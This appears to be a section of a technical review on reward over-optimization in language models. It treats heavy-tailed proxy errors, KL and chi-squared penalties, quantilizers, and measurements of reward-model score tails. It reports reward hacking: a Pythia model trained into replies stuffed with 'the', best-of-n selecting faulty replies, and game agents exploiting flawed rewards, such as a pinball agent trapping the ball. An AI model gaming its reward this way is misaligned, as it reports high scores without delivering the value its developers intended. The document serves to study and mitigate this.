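Real scores have a ceiling, so Z is finite and an optimum exists, but the optimum can change abruptly as β falls. Let V be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the error follow the power law 1/x³ up to a ceiling of 10,000. With β = 400, about 1% of the optimum's replies have an error near the ceiling, and the KL divergence is about 0.2 nats. With β = 300, about 97% of them do, and the KL divergence is about 28 nats. In both cases the gain in true value is 1/β, or about 0.003. A developer who lowered β gradually would see almost no selection, then a sudden jump to replies whose scores are nearly all error.

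Beyond that point the error can't grow any further, and true value starts to rise. A gain of 1 requires β = 1 and a KL divergence of about 35 nats, the same as choosing the best of 5 × 10¹⁵ candidates. Theorem 4 applies to this bounded error, but its limit is too far away to help anyone choose β.

### Would training find these policies?

The theorems prove that there are policies with a high proxy score, a tiny KL divergence and no gain in true value, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that such policies are only one of many families that do well on the objective. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow during training, which might let true value grow too.

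They expect problems if the training set-up rewards a small KL divergence. Suppose a developer passes the average score through a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. Once the score is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective. The remaining way to improve the objective is to shrink the KL divergence, which returns true value to the base level. They also consider a fixed cap on the KL divergence. In their toy model, the system can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits an error in the score, and how extreme each exploit is. When exploits already produce most of the score, making them more extreme raises the score more than improving quality does, so the system gives up quality to stay under the cap.

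Extreme replies are also hard to find in practice, because a learner improves by trying replies and seeing their scores. If only one base reply in a trillion scores above 10,000, a run that samples a billion replies has about a 0.1% chance of trying one before its behaviour changes. Scores that large would also stand out in the training logs. But training can reach an extreme reply in small steps if somewhat unusual replies already score somewhat higher.

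Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial error. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, and treated a reward model's output as true value. They added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote replies full of the word, and the proxy passed a billion. Every additional "the" raised the score. The result shows that ordinary training can find these policies when the error rises steeply and is easy to increase in small steps, though Kwa and colleagues caution that it depends on the training settings.

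### What each limit needs to know about harm

The construction works because a KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the factors by which the chooser changes the base probabilities. Other limits restrict the factors themselves. The quantilizer's guarantee, for example, relies on a cap on the largest factor. If a hidden cost C is never negative, then under such a cap the chooser needs to know only C's average under the base distribution to bound its expected value.

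The chi-squared divergence lies between this cap and the KL divergence. It is the average of P(x)/P₀(x) over the rule's picks, minus 1, so it averages the factor itself and not its logarithm. For any rule,

E_P[C] ≤ E_P₀[C] + √(χ² · Var(C)),

where Var(C) is the variance of the cost in the base distribution. The proof writes the change in expected cost as the base average of (P/P₀ − 1) · (C − E_P₀[C]) and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the first factor is χ² and that of the second is Var(C).

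The corresponding KL bound holds for any positive number s:

E_P[C] ≤ (KL + log E_P₀[exp(sC)]) / s.

This bound is useful only if the average of exp(sC) is finite for some positive s. If the cost C has a power-law tail, that average is infinite for every positive s, so a KL limit does not bound the expected cost.

A 0.01-quantilizer has a largest factor of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6. The table shows the largest expected cost a rule could have if only one of these limited it. The base average is 0.1 in both rows.

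| Hidden harm in the base distribution | Factor at most 100 | Chi-squared at most 99 | KL at most 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 project in 1,000 loses 100 | 10 | 32 | 75 |
| 1 project in a million loses 100,000 | 10 | 995 | 38,000 |

Under the KL limit, a rule could pick the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time. The chi-squared limit reduces this to about 1%, and the cap reduces it to 0.01%. If the harm becomes rarer and larger but its average stays the same, the cap's guarantee doesn't change, while the other two weaken.

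A chi-squared penalty is also large for the construction from Theorem 1. For the 1/u³ tail with c = 10 and t = 10,000, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, and it grows with t. But this protection requires finite variance. If the tail falls as 1/u^1.5, the construction's chi-squared divergence goes to zero as t grows, just as its KL divergence does.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared bound to guarantee something about true value. They assume only that the proxy and the true value have a correlation r above zero in the base distribution. They apply the bound to the part of the score that true value doesn't account for, which has variance 1 − r² when both quantities are in standard deviations. In those units,

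gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The theorem allows the error to be heavy-tailed or to depend on true value, but this generality makes its guarantee weak. In the Gaussian case with unit variances, r is 0.71. Drawing at random from the top half is guaranteed to raise true value by at least 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.56. For the top 1%, the theorem guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 6.2, while it actually rises by 1.88. The guaranteed gain is largest under very mild selection unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

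Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1 between the proxy and the true reward, there are cases where some policy beats the base policy on both, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. A system that maximized the guarantee in such a case would stay with the base policy, which is safe but brings no improvement.

For systems that act over many steps, it also matters which distribution the penalty covers. Penalizing the change in each single action isn't enough, just as quantilizing a long plan step by step isn't. The system can still let a patient's blood sugar drift far out of range, for example. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement in general. They instead penalize the change in how often the system reaches each situation. That quantity has no simple formula, so they train an extra network to estimate it.

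In a simulation of insulin dosing, whether the penalty applied to single actions or to the situations reached mattered much more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Median true reward over five runs, in thousands, was −599 with no penalty and −72.6 for the base policy. The best penalties on single actions gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared, while the best penalties on the situations reached gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. For a chatbot that answers one message, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing situations. There chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the KL penalty's variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't measure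 true reward couldn't identify.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the effects of scarce training data. A reward learned from a limited set of comparisons is unreliable for replies unlike those in the set. The paper shows that a standard KL-based method isn't guaranteed to give good results even when the data cover good replies well, so it proposes a chi-squared penalty.

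### From exponential weights to a quantilizer

KL, chi-squared and the cap on the largest factor all correspond to Rényi divergences of different orders. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and as the order goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest factor. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the rule with the highest average score when the divergence of a given order above 1 is limited. For order 2, the rule gives no weight to candidates below a cutoff and a weight proportional to u − cutoff to those above it. For higher orders the weights rise more slowly above the cutoff, and as the order goes to infinity they become equal, which makes the rule a quantilizer.

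Zhang and colleagues prove that these limits keep the average proxy score finite for tails such as e^(−√u), where a KL limit doesn't. But a finite proxy score doesn't guarantee a gain in true value. Mixing quantilizers with every threshold from the cutoff up gives the weight u − cutoff. So if the error meets the conditions of the theorem on heavy tails and ever stricter cutoffs, true value also returns to the average as the chi-squared limit is loosened. Chi-squared prevents a policy from getting an enormous score with almost no penalty, but a developer still has to choose how hard to select.

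Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model against a proxy whose scores they had raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which makes the tail much heavier without changing the ranking of replies. They judged the results with a larger reward model. Its scores rose and then collapsed during training under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under orders 2 to 10. The pattern was similar when they trained against nonsense token sequences that exploit a reward model. However, the same penalty weight restricts the model more at higher orders, so some of the added stability may come from weaker selection. The power transformation would not have affected best-of-n or quantilizers, because they use only the ranking.

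### Clipping the score

A simpler remedy is to clip the score, replacing any value above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. A bounded score has finite exponential moments, so the KL-penalized objective always has an optimum. As β goes to zero, that optimum becomes a random draw from all candidates at or above the ceiling, so the ceiling determines q. In the example with good and useless projects and Cauchy error, clipping at a score of 1 leads to a draw from the top 37.5%. This is the best quantilizer for that example, and it finds a good project 66.7% of the time. With this ceiling, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.98 nats, however weak the penalty. Clipping at 32 leads to a draw from the top 1%, and only 50.8% of the picks are good.

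Clipping loses the most value when extreme scores are real. Suppose a project's true value exceeds v with probability 1/v³, the error is Gaussian, and the foundation has a million projects. The top scorer is worth about 135 on average. With scores clipped at 10, about 1,000 projects tie for the top score, and the foundation picks one at random, worth about 15 on average. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system rewarded for profit, which is heavy-tailed. If a developer clips that reward, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. Clipping has worked without obvious harm in Atari games, where researchers limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

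A ceiling also does nothing about errors within the normal range of scores. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that gives a bad reply with a small probability and a proxy that rates bad replies slightly above good ones. Suppose that probability is one in 1,000 and the margin is 1 point, so the errors are not heavy-tailed and no score is unusual. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a bad reply by e^(1/β), so 13% of replies are bad at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

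Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the proxy before optimizing it, using expert labels on replies that the optimized model might give. Replies from the base model are a poor source because so few of them are bad. If there are 1,000 different bad replies, and labelling a reply corrects only that reply's score, 1.8 million labels on base-model replies would still leave some bad ones uncorrected with 95% probability. The researchers instead sample from a distribution that covers every model the optimization could plausibly produce, and about 20,000 labels are then enough to correct all 1,000 bad replies with 95% probability. In their experiments on drafting clinical notes and reducing flattery, labelling replies from this wider distribution reduced exploitation of the proxy, while labelling base-model replies did not.

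## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed, and does stronger selection backfire?

Some researchers study the errors of reward models by examining the upper tail of the score distribution. Others select more and more strongly on the scores and track a better measure of quality. The results seem to conflict, because the scores mostly have light tails, yet quality often falls when selection is strong.

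### How to measure a tail

To study the tail of a reward model's scores, researchers sample replies from the base model, score them and sort the scores. A quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot compares each score with the value at the same rank in a reference distribution, such as the Gaussian. The points lie on a straight line if the scores follow the reference distribution, and bend upwards at the upper end if the scores have a heavier tail. The highest of 16,000 scores should lie roughly 4 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are Gaussian, 9 if they are exponential and more than 30 if they follow the power law 1/x³.

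The Hill estimator expresses how heavy a tail is as a number. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest score, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law 1/xᵃ, the average is about 1/a whatever k is, so the law 1/x³ gives about 0.33 for both the top 1% and the top 0.01%. For an exponential distribution, the average keeps shrinking, from about 0.18 for the top 1% to 0.10 for the top 0.01%. Researchers therefore vary k and look for a range where the average stays roughly constant.

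The estimate also depends on where zero lies, and a reward model's zero is arbitrary. Developers usually train these models on pairs of replies, so only differences between scores matter. If scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, adding 10 points to every score would lower the estimate for those originally above 10 from 0.33 to 0.19.

A random sample of n replies will usually miss kinds of reply much rarer than one in n. An adversarial search can look for rare, high-scoring replies by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. Finding one enormous score would be good evidence of a heavy tail. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence of a light tail, because the search examines individual sequences, while the tail depends on the combined probability of all sequences that score that high.

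All three methods measure the tail of the proxy U. Measuring the tail of the error X would require the true value of every reply. If error and true value are independent, though, the score's tail does limit the error's. Let v₀ be the median true value. At least half of all replies are worth v₀ or more, and any of these with an error above t − v₀ scores above t, so

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − v₀).

If the error and the true value are independent, a light-tailed score rules out a heavy upper tail in the error. Without independence this doesn't follow, because a heavy-tailed error could cancel a heavy-tailed true value. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unusual, and treat a light-tailed score as a strong sign of light-tailed error. A heavy-tailed score would be harder to interpret, because the heavy tail could come from the true value, as it might if the score were trading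 profit.

### The measurements of 2024

Kwa and colleagues were the first to try to measure these tails. They scored two kinds of text with two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

| Text | Reward model | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Close to Gaussian |
| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Starling 7B | Ambiguous |
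| 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens by Llama 7B-chat | Starling 7B | Close to Gaussian, with a longer lower tail |

In the ambiguous case, the scores had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range. A power law 1/x⁵ would give that estimate, but the top 1% of an exponential would give roughly the same one. For the text from Llama, the Hill estimate never settled on a stable value. Kwa and colleagues give the Llama case more weight because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

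They then ran an adversarial search against Starling for 1,000 steps. The best input scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produces this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence from Llama of about 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats. It raises the average score by 0.026, which is 1% of the gap between 2.24 and Llama's average of about −0.33. Drawing from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's replies by score would give the same KL divergence and, if the scores are Gaussian, raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

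So the search found nothing like the exploits that a heavy tail would allow, which score high without being too unlikely under the base model. But it maximized the score alone, which leads to gibberish that the base model would almost never write. A search that also penalized improbability would be a harder test, because it would look for those dangerous exploits.

### What later work has measured

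A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi were still calling for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) supplied some in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took partial answers that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote to problems from a mathematics competition, sampled many completions of each, and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. For two partial answers, they drew 5,000 completions each. The full distributions of scores were skewed, but the top 20% closely fitted the upper end of a Gaussian, with R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989 on a Q–Q plot. An exponential tail would give about 0.98 on the same check. They judged the fit by eye for nine more partial answers and found the same pattern.

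This is better evidence of light tails than the 2024 plots, but it covers only one small model, one reward model and one kind of task, and it is weak evidence about errors too rare to appear in the sample. If one completion in 100,000 exploited a flaw in the reward model, a sample of 5,000 would contain none 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues use the tail of the scores to predict the best of N draws from far fewer than N samples. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the top tenth of the scores, find the Gaussian whose top tenth has the same two values, and predict the average maximum of N draws from that Gaussian. For N = 1,000, the prediction is the mean of the top tenth plus 3.61 times its standard deviation. The table shows how well this works when the tail isn't Gaussian, assuming the top tenth is known exactly.

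| True distribution of scores | Predicted best of 1,000 | Actual average best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Power law 1/x³ | 10.0 | 13.5 |

Comparing predictions with actual best-of-N scores is therefore another test for a heavy tail. How fast the best score grows with N gives the same information. In the bounds that Zhang and colleagues derive, the average maximum of N scores with a tail like e^(−x^θ) grows as (log N)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand samples to a million then multiplies the average maximum by about 1.4 for a Gaussian tail, 2 for an exponential one and 4 for e^(−√x).

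In May 2026 the same three researchers built a training method on the Gaussian assumption in *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026). They note that ordinary training raises the average score of a single reply, although many developers then use the model with best-of-N, where only the top scores count. Their method estimates the top of the score distribution from a few replies per prompt, extrapolates to the best of N, and trains the model to raise that estimate, with a KL penalty. They report better best-of-N performance than a standard method on instruction-following tasks. They also say that earlier work supports Gaussian tails across several pairs of language model and reward model, but the February 2026 plots don't establish that much.

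Both papers target the proxy. The February experiments used competition problems with checkable answers, but the main measure was the total score from the reward model. With 1,000 samples per problem, the new search method scored 120.2 on one set of problems and plain best-of-N scored 92.9, but those totals don't measure how many answers were right. The training method is also a concern because it rewards spread, whether the spread comes from error or from quality. If a developer uses the top tenth and N = 1,000, an extra point of standard deviation in the top scores counts as much as 3.6 extra points in their mean.

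Some papers describe reward scores as heavy-tailed, but not always on strong evidence or in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward model scores, although its measurements mostly suggested light tails. For their own experiments with controlled tails, Zhang and colleagues had to make the scores heavy-tailed artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term for scores on a scale from 0 to 1 that pile up near the top. It applies a version of the Hill estimator to the gap between each score and 1. In its model, an estimate of 2 means that 32% of replies score above 0.9, and an estimate of 0.1 means that one in ten billion does. Any distribution on such a scale is bounded, so it has light tails in the usual sense. However, the estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, with 1,024 replies each, and a sample that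 pools many prompts can hide such differences.

Researchers can also look at the distribution of V when a large reward model stands in for true value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and 8,192 replies to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer lower tail than upper tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so by this model's scores, outstanding replies were somewhat rarer than a Gaussian would suggest.

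### What happens to true value as selection gets stronger

Most experiments on over-optimization follow a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2022. They used a fixed reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained proxy models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and measured the result with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold score in their experiments first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, then peaked and declined.

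Gaussian scores would give the square root, but with independent Gaussian error the gold score would have kept rising instead of declining. The same literature review reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the design with best-of-n. The base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the gold model was AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences, and the proxies had 44 million parameters each. The researchers trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either all labels correct or 25% of them wrong, using four random seeds for each setting. Each proxy then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. The gold score rose with n, peaked and then fell in runs where hacking "manifests", a wording that implies the fall wasn't universal.

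In a more controlled test, the same researchers took 60,000 replies to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except in the top few per cent, where a higher proxy meant a lower true score. If the top 5% are faulty, best-of-10 picks a faulty reply 40% of the time and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. From about n = 50, randomly drawing one of the n replies with well-chosen weights earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

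The paper's theorem that true reward turns at most once as selection strengthens is too strong as stated. Suppose replies are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance of picking a good reply is 40% with a single sample, 61% with best-of-3, 5% with best-of-50 and 99% with best-of-5,000, so it turns twice. The claim does hold if m itself turns at most once, by the result of Gui and colleagues. A developer therefore can't be sure that true reward will keep falling after a peak, or that it will keep rising.

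A gold model also makes errors, so a falling gold score could partly reflect those. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multiple-choice questions on mathematics and chemistry, all with checkable answers. They sampled 4,096 answers per question from each of three small language models, scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, and varied N from 1 to 1,024. The share of correct answers rose at first as N increased under every selection rule. With best-of-N and with exponential weights, it typically fell again at large N, while the proxy score kept rising. With a more cautious rule, which used weights proportional to the score, it levelled off early. This prevented the fall but also missed gains where the proxy was reliable.

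Quality can therefore fall within a thousand samples, but how often it does depends on the proxy. Gui and colleagues found that high-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measured quality against N, up to N = 30, for 15 combinations of task and reward model. A simple formula predicted the curves with an average error of 2.9%. It mainly uses an effective correlation, the weighted sum of a positive and a negative correlation between proxy and quality. In two combinations these nearly cancelled, so 30 samples gave little more quality than one.

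More training data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached, for N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for the square root of the number and 0.571 for the number itself. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so growth is clearly very slow but its exact form is uncertain. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

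The paper's theory, which treats the true values of replies as independent Gaussian draws, gives a reason. In this theory, a policy can do better than average only among the replies that appear in the comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, however strong the selection. The paper therefore recommends a KL budget of about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and one reply in 1,000 relevant, that is 5.7 nats, about the KL divergence of best-of-800 sampling. A developer would have to guess p, which is a stylized quantity, so the recommendation is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow with data than for setting its size.

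### Why true value can fall when the scores look Gaussian

The two bodies of evidence don't conflict, because light-tailed scores don't make argmax safe. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. In the example where projects are good or useless and the error is Cauchy, argmax over 1,000 projects finds a good one just 50.2% of the time. Replacing each score by its arctangent would squeeze all scores into the range from −1.57 to 1.57 and keep their order. A Q–Q plot or a Hill estimate would then show no heavy tail, but argmax would still find a good project 50.2% of the time.

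In the notation U = V + X, the error of the squeezed score is bounded, but it now depends on true value. It lies between −1.57 and 1.57 for a useless project and between −2.57 and 0.57 for a good one. So a well-behaved score distribution is compatible with any shape of m, unless one also assumes that the error is independent of true value. The tail of the scores matters more directly for training with a KL penalty, because exponential weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

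The usual way of training reward models may itself keep scores small. Under the standard loss, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. A gap of 10 points already means odds of 22,000 to 1, and training on comparisons of ordinary replies does little to produce larger gaps. If this is right, light tails are partly a result of the log-odds scale, and they are weak evidence about whether the model ranks the top replies correctly.

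A heavy tail in the scores that begins beyond the reach of a few thousand samples can't explain a fall that occurs by N = 1,000. If best-of-1,000 regularly picks bad replies, such replies must make up something like one in 1,000 of the base distribution, and a sample of 16,000 would contain about 16 of them. They would be in the plots, with scores that look unremarkable. Very rare errors are still a concern for training, which can move a model so far from where it began that it often gives replies no sample from the base model would include.

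A light-tailed error that is independent of true value can still make m fall temporarily, as the botched trials did, because only log-concavity guarantees that m never falls. But independence does guarantee that selecting for a high score yields at least as much true value, on average, as a random draw. So if a developer sees true value fall from its peak but stay above the base model's level, the error may be independent and not log-concave, or it may depend on true value. If true value falls below that level, the error must depend on it.

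Some results do fall below it, including the six combinations from Gui and colleagues, though chance could explain a few of these. The chatbot that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty also ended far below its base model. The chatbot is weaker evidence because training is not pure selection from the base distribution, but so large a fall is hard to explain with independent noise. Dependence between the error and the true value is therefore the best supported explanation where selection does serious damage. For milder declines, the published curves don't distinguish between dependence and an independent error that isn't log-concave.

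### Quantilizers against maximizers in three games

Nearly all of these experiments compare stronger and weaker versions of best-of-n or of training. Carey tested quantilizers directly in 2019, in three simulated games. He gave the agent a flawed reward and used the original score, or a version of it, as the true value.

| Game | Proxy | True value | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Minus the number of steps taken | 901 |
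| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a charge for trapping the ball | 380 |

The maximizers were agents that learned by trial and error to raise the proxy, and all of them exploited it, earning high proxy scores but low true ones. The car parked on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish line, where the episode would have ended and the reward stopped. The hopper leaned forward and fell over. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

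To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate them. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs each, and for an imitator trained on all the demonstrations. The quantilizers earned more true value than the maximizer in all three games.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger q were about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Their advantage over the maximizer in those two games came from copying people, and selecting among the demonstrations added nothing. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on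 these tasks.

Theory favored the quantilizer in Video Pinball. It has a guarantee only there, because the hidden part of true value is never positive in that game. Two practical matters probably explain why the results differed. First, forward lean in Hopper correlated with true performance among the human players, so selecting the demonstrations with the most lean also selected good ones. Second, the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't consistently raise even the proxy score.

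The guarantee for a quantilizer applies to the exact distribution over the top fraction q. A network that imitates a few demonstrations only approximates that distribution, and its mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstrator met. Best-of-n on sampled replies avoids this problem because every candidate is a draw from the base distribution. Choosing at random among the highest-scoring samples also avoids it, and would be a simple way to compare quantilization with argmax on the reward models described above.
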